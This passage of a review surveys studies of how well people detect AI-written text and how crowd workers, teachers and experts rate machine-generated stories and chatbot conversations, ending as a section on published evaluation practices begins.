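Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, addressed this last weakness by measuring features of the texts and checking which were associated with readers' guesses. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged profiles like those on job, dating and home-rental sites, some written by real users and some by language models. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying for correct answers didn't help (51.6%), and neither did telling people immediately whether they were right (51.2%).

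Readers agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, even though their accuracy was close to chance. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that readers shared some mistaken ideas about machine writing. For example, readers were 5% more likely to attribute a profile to AI if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. They also associated long words and unusual word pairs with AI, although both were more common in human profiles. First-person language and mentions of family made a profile seem human, but neither was a reliable sign of who wrote it.

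To measure some of the features, the researchers had asked a separate group of 1,300 crowd workers whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. These workers called 13.6% of the AI profiles nonsensical, compared with 9.6% of the human ones, and 12.7% repetitive, compared with 7.1%. A rule that attributed a profile to AI if at least one in three of these workers found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, while readers who had to name the author directly were right only 51.7% of the time. So crowd workers could notice some of the relevant faults when asked about them. Although the rule's accuracy was still modest, this fits the finding from summaries that people answer narrower questions better.

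Jakesch and colleagues also fooled readers by training software on the earlier guesses and having it pick the AI profiles that readers were most likely to think human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

Readability is another misleading cue. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, each about 100 words long, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants chose first the text they found easier to read, then the one they thought was human. Among those who received no feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when the text they found easier to read was also the human one. They seem to have assumed that a person wrote the text that was easier to read.

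This group was right 55.4% of the time, and did worse than chance when it was most confident. A second group, which learned the right answer after each of its 17 pairs, was right 65.1% of the time and improved with practice. In that group, readability influenced the answers less, and highly confident answers were usually right. Jakesch and colleagues' participants did not benefit from feedback, but they saw profiles instead of matched pairs. Matched pairs make the difference easier to learn because both texts continue the same original. Most of the Czech participants also had university degrees and came from a pool of volunteers and students, so crowd workers might learn more slowly.

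### Readers who recognise machine text

Some people can detect machine writing without any training from researchers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers through Upwork at $2 an article. The articles were complete nonfiction pieces of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. But the four freelancers who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 56.7% of the machine articles as AI-generated, along with about 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5.

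The other five, whom the study calls experts, often used language models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. They recognised 92.7% of the machine texts among the same articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for machine text. They then judged 240 more articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or instructed the model to disguise. The majority vote of the five was wrong on one article out of 300.

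The four other freelancers read the same articles and were close to chance, so the longer texts cannot explain this success. The way Russell and colleagues recruited the experts may explain some of it. One of their first five recruits did almost perfectly, so they looked for four more people with similar backgrounds. The group was small, and its members' experience as editors and writers may have helped as much as their use of ChatGPT. One expert still did badly, taking contractions and slang as signs of a human author and recognising only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the disguised ones.

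The experts also relied heavily on form, mentioning vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, and grammar and punctuation in 24.8%. But they had more accurate ideas about how machines write. They knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the less experienced readers distrusted any fancy word. They also knew that people make more grammatical errors than the models do, when the less experienced readers expected the opposite.

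This complicates the conclusion that Clark and colleagues drew from their workers' reasons. Form can help a reader who knows what to look for work out who wrote a text, but it is a poor guide to whether the text is true. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because it did not seem to matter much to their readers' decisions. Their experts might therefore recognise a machine-written paragraph about Lake Baikal from its vocabulary without noticing that it gave the wrong depth for the lake.

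Wang and colleagues also found high accuracy, with 19 readers averaging 87.6% over 16 collections of text in nine languages. The readers were students and researchers in language technology, each judging text in their native language. They usually saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to pick the human one, which is easier than judging a text alone. They often noticed that human writers gave more specific names, dates and figures. Averages for individual collections ranged from 100% for some news articles to about 50% for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, and most of these averages came from one or two readers.

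### Results since 2025

Most tests of people without this experience still find them close to chance. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists a 2025 experiment in which 600 Mechanical Turk workers could not distinguish AI text from human text, and another in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (2026), Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues sorted 390 Japanese readers by whether they explained their decisions by intuition, phrasing, sentence structure or broader patterns in the text. Those who cited broader patterns did best but still scored near chance. All the readers judged the same seven machine texts and one human text, so the result may depend on those texts.

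In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) firmly conclude from 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people that humans cannot tell model-written news from human-written news. But models had written about 98% of the items. If the judgements were spread evenly, fewer than 50 concerned human articles, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. Accuracy also declined after about 30 items, which may be a problem when crowd workers judge long batches.

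People are better at spotting generated text when nobody has tried to disguise it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of the survey answers they read from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Separate detection rules also flagged 80% of the participants they suspected. The paper attributes the raters' success mostly to respondents making little effort to avoid detection, and expects the method to become less useful.

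The useful cues also change from one model to the next. *StoryScope* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em-dashes, and cites a study in which training a model to imitate human style reduced the detection rate for its creative writing from 97% to 3%. The readers in the studies above mostly saw text by models from 2024 or earlier. Learning to recognise GPT-4o by its favourite words may therefore help less with a newer model.

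Software can find differences that untrained readers miss. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge more than 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the entirely machine-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o had correctly judged whether prose was written by a human or a machine 55% of the time, the same score as the crowd workers who had practised on three examples.

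## Stories rated by crowd workers and by English teachers

Researchers who develop story-writing models usually test whether the stories make sense by having crowd workers score them. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave the same stories to Mechanical Turk workers and to English teachers. The teachers scored human stories well above GPT-2's on everything except grammar. The workers gave both similar scores until the researchers showed them a human story and a GPT-2 story together.

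### Two hundred prompts and four scores

The stories came from a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others write a story from it. In one premise, ten legendary dentists review every toothpaste, and nine of them are hunting the tenth. Karpinska and colleagues picked 200 of these premises, each with a human-written story. They fine-tuned GPT-2, or trained it further, on other stories from the forum, then had it write a story for each premise. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer, ending on a full sentence.

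Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt, and likability (how much they enjoyed it). Only the ends of the scale had labels, "lowest" and "highest". Karpinska and colleagues chose this format because it was the most common in 45 earlier papers they surveyed.

Three workers scored each story, for 20 cents a story. For the results below, they had to live in an English-speaking country and have at least 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 90%. Each experiment used new workers. The three teachers, whom the researchers knew personally, each had a degree or certificate in teaching English to speakers of other languages. They scored all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories, using the same web page as the workers. Nobody told either group that a machine had written some of the stories.

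These are the average scores. In the rows marked "together", workers scored both stories for a prompt on the same page.

| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Human, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Crowd | Human, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Crowd | Human, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Crowd | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
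| Crowd, together | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd, together | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The teachers found GPT-2's grammar as good as people's. They scored GPT-2 furthest below people on relevance, by 1.28 points, because many of its stories soon strayed from the prompt. These three teachers were acquaintances of the researchers, but three other certified teachers, hired through Upwork, got similar results. They also found no real difference in grammar and scored the human stories higher for coherence, by 4.55 to 3.99.

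When workers scored GPT-2's stories on their own, they rated them 0.02 to 0.27 points lower for relevance than the human stories, depending on the day. In Karpinska and colleagues' statistical tests, the human stories scored significantly higher for coherence and relevance on the first day, for relevance and likability on the second, and for coherence on the third. Their conclusion that the workers failed to distinguish the two kinds of story is therefore a little too strong. But the differences were small, and a researcher who had collected human ratings on only one of those days would have reached a different conclusion about GPT-2's weaknesses depending on the day.

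The workers' four averages for GPT-2 were also close, ranging from 3.42 to 3.94, while the teachers' ranged from 2.54 to 4.56. SummEval's crowd workers similarly gave a summary much the same score on every measure. Good grammar may have pulled up the other GPT-2 scores, but careless clicking would also produce four similar averages, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

### Two stories on one page

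In the "together" condition, workers read a prompt, a human story and a GPT-2 story, and were paid 35 cents to score both stories. They now rated GPT-2 lower than the human writers by 0.44 points on coherence, 0.79 on relevance and 0.49 on likability. They still gave both similar scores for grammar, as the teachers had.

Most of the change came from lower scores for GPT-2. Its relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70, while the score for human stories stayed within the range of the earlier days. Karpinska and colleagues attribute this to calibration, meaning how raters decide what each point on the scale stands for. Suppose GPT-2 answers the dentist prompt with a story about a soldier who comes home to an empty house. A worker who sees only this story may assume that the writer took some liberties and give it a 3 for relevance. The same worker might give it a 1 after seeing it next to a story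 about a dentist on the run. Workers who read a batch of off-topic stories may also become more generous, since the scale has no description of a 3.

So crowd workers could recognise a fault of content when they had something on the page to compare it with. Even then, their agreement was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the relevance of GPT-2's stories and −0.04 for their likability. An average over 600 scores can separate two kinds of story even if each score is mostly noise. A researcher could therefore use such ratings to decide which of two systems writes more relevant stories, but not to pick out individual irrelevant stories.

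The teachers agreed much better on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, with an alpha of 0.54. Their alpha for coherence was only 0.17, and their agreement on the grammar of GPT-2's stories was no better than chance. This is partly because they gave nearly every story a 4 or 5 for grammar, and alpha is low when scores hardly vary.

### Different days, different workers

Karpinska and colleagues ran the task with human-written stories on three weekdays, launching it between 11:00 and 11:30 a.m. Pacific time with the same requirements for workers. Average likability was 3.37 on the first day and 3.73 on the second. Alpha was low on the first day, between 0.11 and 0.27 for the four scores, and close to zero for all four on the second.

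Requiring a good record on the site made little difference. Workers who had met no requirements gave the human stories 3.92 for coherence and 3.66 for relevance, close to the screened workers' scores. Where the workers lived mattered more. When the researchers admitted only people from countries where English is not the main language, the human stories got 3.45 for coherence and 3.25 for relevance, both significantly lower than the scores workers in English-speaking countries gave to GPT-2. Anyone who compared the first group's scores for human stories with the second group's scores for GPT-2 would have concluded that GPT-2 writes better stories than people do. Researchers run a similar risk when they score only their own model's output and compare the result with numbers from an earlier paper, because they usually know little about the earlier raters.

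### Thirteen seconds a story

Mechanical Turk's record of how long each task takes is misleading because workers often accept several tasks at once in different browser tabs and do them one after another, while the clock runs on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues therefore measured the time between consecutive submissions. One worker averaged 360 seconds a story by Mechanical Turk's record. By the corrected measure, the average was 22 seconds and the median 13, about a quarter of what the fastest teacher needed. The stories ran to roughly 130 words, so a worker who spent 13 seconds on one would have to read 600 words a minute and would have no time left to choose four scores.

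The researchers then removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, which they considered a low bar. This removed about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Stricter entry requirements barely helped, since the same filter still removed 35% of the ratings from workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. Requesters seldom reject work, so nearly everyone on the site has a high approval rate.

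On the second day, removing the hurried workers raised the average coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The hurried workers had been underrating coherent stories. If they clicked more or less at random, they would also have raised the scores of bad stories, further narrowing the gap between human and machine stories. However, the researchers give filtered averages only for human stories, so they didn't test whether hurried workers raised the machine stories' scores.

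Working time is a useful but fairly crude check. It identifies workers who cannot have read the text, but it doesn't measure how well the others read it. Averages are harder to interpret than medians because workers take breaks between submissions. The crowd averaged 135 seconds per human-written story and 92 per GPT-2 story, longer than the teachers in both cases, but this doesn't show that the crowd read more carefully.

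### What the teachers found difficult

The teachers slowed down when rating GPT-2's stories, from 70 seconds a story to 87. In interviews afterwards, they said coherence was the hardest quality to score in these stories. They did not know that a machine had written them, so they kept trying to work out what the author meant by the stranger sentences. They found relevance the easiest to score.

All three teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Most of the crowd workers scored only one or two. The teachers also said that seeing the human and GPT-2 stories together would have helped them, and asked for a written guide to what each score meant.

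Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 scores on which they had disagreed most. In about a fifth of cases, the disagreement disappeared when they scored the story again, which suggests an earlier lapse of attention. Other disagreements came from what a teacher knew about the world or how they treated slang. One teacher gave a story in slang a high grammar score because the slang suited the prompt, while the other marked it down as incorrect English. After talking, they agreed on 80% of the stories.

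Scoring 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the teachers from Upwork. Karpinska and colleagues recommend hiring experts whenever possible. The first group cost 30% more than Mechanical Turk, which seems modest given that a speed filter may remove 42% of the crowd ratings. But most researchers can't recruit three English teachers from among their friends, so the Upwork price is probably more realistic.

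### How much calibration explains

The comparison between teachers and workers was not quite fair. The same three teachers scored both sets, always beginning with the human stories, so they had read 200 mostly coherent stories before they scored GPT-2's. The workers who scored only GPT-2's stories had no human stories to compare them with, and many rated only a few. Some of the teachers' apparent skill may come from this experience with the task.

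The side-by-side condition gives a rough idea of how much calibration matters. When workers scored the stories separately, they rated GPT-2's coherence 0.21 points below that of human stories, on average over the three days. When they saw both stories together, the gap grew to 0.44, about halfway to the teachers' gap of 0.65. For relevance and likability, the gap moved 55% and 63% of the way to the teachers'. These figures could overstate calibration's effect on the teachers, who never saw the two stories side by side. A cleaner test would have new teachers score only GPT-2's stories, or have the same workers score both sets a week apart.

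Hurry might account for much of the rest. If 42% of the workers' scores had no connection with the story and the other 58% matched the teachers', the gap would be 0.58 × 0.65, or about 0.38 points, on coherence and 0.74 on relevance. The workers who saw both stories produced gaps of 0.44 and 0.79. The share of hurried ratings varied so much between experiments that this calculation is weak evidence, but it is consistent with careful crowd workers judging about as well as the teachers once they have a comparison. It also suggests that the way researchers usually set the task is more at fault than the workers themselves.

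### Readers of newer fiction

GPT-2's stories had obvious faults, such as ignoring the prompt. Later models rarely do that in a short piece, and lay and expert readers have since disagreed mostly about taste.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five earlier collections of ratings by 101 readers. For four of the collections, they report how often readers favoured the machine's text over the human one:

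| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

More expert readers liked the machine's work less. But the human writers also get better down the table, so business students might well have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too.

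To find out what readers valued, Marco and colleagues used software to measure 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict from these features which of two texts the reader had scored higher, then grouped readers by the features that most affected the predictions. One group, mostly lay readers, gave weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, mostly experts, gave weight to variety of theme, sentence rhythm and shifts in mood. Marco and colleagues call the first group surface-focused, although sentence rhythm is surely a surface feature too. Each reader judged texts from only one collection, so the grouping may partly reflect the texts. These features also cannot show which readers noticed a contradiction in a plot.

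Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided the first problem by giving both groups the same texts. Their experts were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and their lay readers were 516 college graduates from Prolific. The experts and three language models from 2024 wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Hemingway and Han Kang. Both groups then compared a human passage with a machine passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they were shown the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The experts never judged their own work.

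In the first round, the models got the same instructions and 20 sample excerpts as the human writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the machine's passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If *p* is the probability of choosing the machine's, then

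odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

and a ratio of 1 means no preference. In the table, the percentages for the prompted models come from applying this formula to the published ratios.

| Machine passages | Question | Experts chose machine | Lay readers chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Better written | 27% (ratio 0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted models | Closer in style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
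| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Better written | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Closer in style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

In the first round, experts and lay readers preferred opposite passages for writing quality. The experts also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa (another measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.41 on this question, against 0.08 for the lay readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to varied tastes, but it could equally reflect hurried reading. They excluded lay readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two passages can together run to 900 words, so someone reading at 1,800 words a minute would have passed. They also required a written explanation for every choice and removed people who had used AI to write it, which should have caught some of the careless readers.

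After fine-tuning, the experts came to favour the machine's passages, probably because of their style. Among the prompted passages, the experts, unlike the lay readers, tended to reject those that a commercial AI detector scored as most machine-like. The number of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés, and the share of the machine's passages that the detector recognised fell from 97% to 3%. The experts' advantage in the first round may therefore have come from greater sensitivity to surface form. Nobody checked whether they also noticed more errors of content.

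How much the two groups still differed after fine-tuning depends on how their choices are counted. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment, uses the majority vote on each pair of passages. By that count, the gap between experts and lay readers on writing quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7, which was not statistically significant. Chakrabarty and colleagues analysed the individual choices and found that lay readers still favoured the machine's writing by a significantly wider margin than the experts did.

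Other recent tests used only lay readers. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026), 101 people from Prolific compared ten competition-winning stories with GPT-4o's stories on the same themes. They enjoyed the GPT-4o story more in 67% of comparisons, but the study cannot show whether experts would have chosen differently. Klinge and colleagues also asked which story was kitschier. In a pilot study, the answers split almost evenly because people understood the word in opposite ways. In the main study, readers first picked a definition. Those who took kitsch to mean emotionally loaded writing named GPT-4o's story in 85% of their judgements, while those who took it to mean bad art did so in only 32%.

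Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story also change their scores. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* describes experiments by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg with three stories from literary journals and three by ChatGPT. In the first, 1,682 adults each read one story, according to LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek account of the same work. Those who read a ChatGPT story rated it higher for quality and found it more absorbing. But readers also rated a story higher when told that a person wrote it, whether or not this was true. With only three stories of each kind, one weak journal story could have changed the result.

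Readers may judge AI writing more favourably when the passages are short. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. The data and statistics website FlowingData (2026) objected that such passages do not require sustained coherence, and guessed that longer ones would favour human writers for now. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers who judged passages from whole books still preferred the human translations, and generally thought the machine's version good enough as a first draft for a human translator to edit.

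## Conversations with chatbots rated by crowd workers

A chatbot's reply can be friendly and well phrased and still contradict something it said earlier in the conversation. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) includes a conversation in which someone told the chatbot Blender2 about plans to meet friends from church. The bot replied that this sounded like a lot of fun and that it had not been to church in a long time, then asked how long the person had been going. When the person answered that it had been many years, the bot replied, "I don't think I've ever been to a church service in my life."

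A rater who saw only that last reply would find nothing wrong with it. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to have raters judge single replies or whole conversations, and whether to have them chat with the bot or read someone else's chat.

### Five ways to compare two bots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried five rating methods on the same four bots. They expected a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to do best. Its developers had fine-tuned it on dialogues and set a minimum length for its replies. Each of the other three bots lacked one of these advantages. One had no minimum length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had no fine-tuning on dialogue.

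Each side sent six messages per conversation. In most conversations, a crowd worker played an assigned character and talked to a bot, but for one method the bots talked to themselves. Workers judged which bot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. When workers rated one bot at a time, Smith and colleagues randomly drew ratings of two bots and counted how often the full BlenderBot scored higher.

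The table shows how often the full BlenderBot won. Each range covers the three questions.

| Method | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller bot | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bot, each reply | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| One bot, whole conversation | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |
| Two bots, each reply | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Two bots, whole conversations with people | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
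| Two bots, whole conversations with themselves | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |

The methods almost always agreed on which bot was better, but the margins varied widely. The full BlenderBot won 44 of the 45 comparisons and got 49% in the other. Workers who compared replies while chatting found it more human than the bot without dialogue training 93% of the time, compared with 54% for workers who read finished conversations. A researcher who used the second method with few raters could easily have found no difference.

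The methods agreed on the winner slightly less than these results suggest. For the two methods that rated each reply, Smith and colleagues left out the earliest replies and scored each conversation as a single win or loss, because doing so best separated the bots. When every reply counted equally, the smaller bot was slightly ahead on two of the three questions in the side-by-side comparison.

Some of the workers' preferences concerned form. Both bots in the length comparison were the same model, and the minimum length helped much more when workers could see both bots' replies. As with summaries, a preference for length may be reasonable, and workers who chose the longer replies often gave reasons that included words like "information" and "detailed". Workers preferred the large BlenderBot's first reply to the small one's only 26% to 31% of the time, possibly because the large one began with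 "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

Workers also noticed faults in content. When they preferred the full BlenderBot to the bot without dialogue training, their reasons often included the words "follows", "responds" and "contradicts". Like the Mechanical Turk workers who scored two stories on one page, they could recognise an irrelevant reply when they had a better one next to it.

Workers' ratings of the later replies predicted their score for the whole conversation better than their ratings of the earlier ones did. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers remembered the latest replies best. If so, a contradiction near the start of a long chat may barely affect the final score.

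A rating method is sensitive if it can detect a difference between two bots with few ratings. Low sensitivity does not prove that raters relied on surface form. The large and small BlenderBots may have scored similarly because they were about equally good. Hurried work, differences in taste and small samples also hide real differences, and Smith and colleagues had only about 68 whole-conversation scores per bot for each question. They did not count the errors in the replies, so their results don't show how many the workers missed.

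### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Finch and colleagues developed ABC-Eval, a method that records specific faults. They had 46 undergraduates hold 400 conversations, averaging 30 messages each, with four bots and rate them afterwards. Other raters then scored whole conversations from 1 to 5, scored each reply from 1 to 5, compared pairs of conversations, or used ABC-Eval.

In ABC-Eval, a rater reads a conversation and answers yes or no to whether each of the bot's replies shows certain behaviours. The 16 behaviours include the bot contradicting itself or the user, getting a fact wrong, violating common sense, ignoring the user and showing empathy. A bot's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it.

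Raters could not keep track of many labels at once. In the first pilot, each task had four to nine labels, and agreement was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18). Finch and colleagues then divided the labels into tasks of one to four, and alpha among raters with graduate-level education rose from 0.39 to 0.50. They also had raters practise on three conversations with known answers and explained their mistakes after each one. Only raters who got nearly everything right in the third could go on to the real task.

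In the main study, two raters labelled each of 100 conversations, and they agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the Likert ratings or comparisons. Practice, as well as the simpler questions, may explain part of this. The behaviour labels also predicted the students' quality ratings of their own conversations better overall. Labels for consistency, relevance and emotional understanding were especially useful.

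The labels could also distinguish the bots with fewer conversations than ratings of whole conversations could. With 32 conversations per bot, the label for false facts showed a statistically significant difference between all six pairs of bots, and the label for self-contradiction did so for five. A 1-to-5 rating of a whole conversation's consistency distinguished two pairs, and a rating of its overall quality distinguished one.

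Yet false facts were poor predictors of how highly the students rated a conversation, while violations of common sense were among the best. Without looking anything up, students could recognise nonsense more easily than a wrong date. False facts were also rare for at least one bot, appearing in fewer than 1% of Blender2's replies, which makes it harder to predict ratings from them. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because correct facts appeared in about 20% of Blender2's replies and were poor predictors too. Perhaps students who were chatting about whatever they liked didn't much care about facts.

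The students rated by overall impression, and nobody had asked them to check anything. A label that predicts their ratings well therefore identifies what they noticed and cared about, which may leave out serious errors.

With its final set of labels, ABC-Eval took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with 20 minutes for rating every reply from 1 to 5 and less than three for rating the whole conversation. The raters earned about $20 an hour and came from SurgeHQ, an annotation company that selected them for past performance. Finch and colleagues also tried Mechanical Turk workers at about $10 an hour, but too few passed the training. The study therefore supports using ABC-Eval with selected and trained raters, but doesn't show how it would work with an ordinary crowd.

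### The church conversation scored both ways

Blender2 made six replies in the printed part of the church conversation. Its grammar was good, it reacted warmly and it asked questions. If one rater gave the conversation a 4 for overall quality and another gave it a 3, the scores would not show whether either had noticed the contradiction. The second rater might just have found the small talk dull. Raters may also have forgotten the remark about church by the end, since the conversation moved on to films and video games.

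With behaviour labels, the rater would mark the fifth reply as a self-contradiction, for a rate of one in six replies, or about 17%. The question about how long the person had been going to church would count as a follow-up. None of the replies would count as a factual error, because none contains a claim about the outside world.

The rater still has to use some judgement, since a strict reader might object that someone who has never been to church also hasn't been in a long time. And yes-or-no questions would not help a rater spot a believable false figure, such as the wrong depth for Lake Baikal.

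### Unsupported statements in the training data

Some chatbots base their replies on a document, so raters can check the replies against it. Developers have often trained these bots on conversations written by crowd workers. In one collection, Wizard of Wikipedia, one of the two speakers could draw on a short Wikipedia passage. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked two linguists to compare 200 of that speaker's replies with the passages. They found that 19.7% were entirely unsupported and another 42.3% were partly unsupported, or 62% in total. The totals for two similar collections were 66.5% and 63.9%.

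Dziri and colleagues call all of these replies hallucinations, but many contain no invented facts. Their definition includes opinions, feelings and true statements that are missing from the passage. About half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia were personal disclosures, such as what the speaker liked or had done. Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Rome was built in 1776* by putting unverifiable chitchat in a separate category.

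Most models trained on the collections produced an even higher share of unsupported replies. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2 gave unsupported replies 81.2% of the time, DoHA 68.5%, and CTRL, whose training encouraged it to stick to the passage, only 36%. However, 42% of CTRL's replies were faithful but failed as conversation, often because they copied large parts of the passage without responding to what the other speaker had said. Raters would need separate questions about faithfulness and relevance to catch both faults.

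Crowd workers could do this kind of checking. Dziri and colleagues selected four reliable Mechanical Turk workers to judge 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, and they found 74.4% at least partly unsupported. Both samples came from the same collection, so the workers may have been stricter than the linguists. The workers agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.89 for the linguists. The source passages averaged 27 words, so the workers could quickly compare each reply with the whole source.

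The study shows that crowd workers wrote the unsupported replies and that developers used them as examples of good conversation, but it doesn't show that raters had approved them. The bots also didn't need such examples to be pleasant. *FaithDial* (2022) edited the hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, and people found the models trained on the corrected version more cooperative and engaging.

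People using a conversational search system usually have no short passage to check each reply against. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) found that users could not recognise factual errors, and that a missing or invalid source did not reduce their confidence. The study suggests that fluent replies may make errors harder to spot. In the evaluation of *WikiChat* (2023), by contrast, GPT-4 extracted individual claims from the bot's replies, and three raters read five passages of evidence about each claim before judging it correct, incorrect or impossible to verify.

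### Newer studies of long conversations

Raters can also disagree about which part of a conversation a question refers to. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), two annotators' agreement on empathy averaged a kappa of 0.764 for single exchanges and 0.644 for longer conversations. The study attributes the drop to uncertainty about which turn to judge.

Agreement between raters seems to depend more on the wording of the question than on the length of the conversation. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged whether 421 user messages in multi-turn conversations sounded natural. A majority judged 82.1% of the messages natural, but alpha was only 0.069. Alpha was low partly because most answers were "natural", but the annotators' standards clearly differed too, since one called 11.9% of the messages natural and another called all of them natural. By contrast, *ConvoDrift* (2026) reports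 an alpha of 0.76 for whether the tone shifted during a conversation, based on 175 conversations that three annotators each read.

Agreement among ordinary crowd workers falls between these results. In *FACE* (2025), 109 workers rated 467 conversations with recommendation systems. Their agreement averaged an alpha of 0.436, compared with 0.327 for the same qualities in an older collection. Each judgement took about eight seconds.

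*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers with experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The replies were written by people, but rating them is similar to rating a chatbot's. Across 21 questions about the replies, median agreement (kappa) was 0.58 among experts, 0.33 between crowd workers and experts, and 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and experts.

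The crowd workers also gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter told a person in difficulty that "we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody goes through, but one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings and another that it showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers gave supporters credit for good intentions. This would be a different mistake from judging a reply by its grammar or style.

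Where crowd workers and experts disagree, the crowd may not always be wrong. Some of the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions they answered, their ratings agreed more closely with the crowd's than with the experts', with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people who asked for support may both have given high scores out of politeness. Still, if a reply is meant to make someone feel understood, that person's own judgement is surely at least as relevant as an expert's.

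## What surveys found about how human evaluations are run

Most researchers who collect human ratings do so to show that their new system writes better than an older one, and they describe the ratings briefly near the end of a paper. Several groups have read large numbers of these papers and tallied which details the researchers gave, what they asked raters and how many texts they used.

### Details missing from published papers

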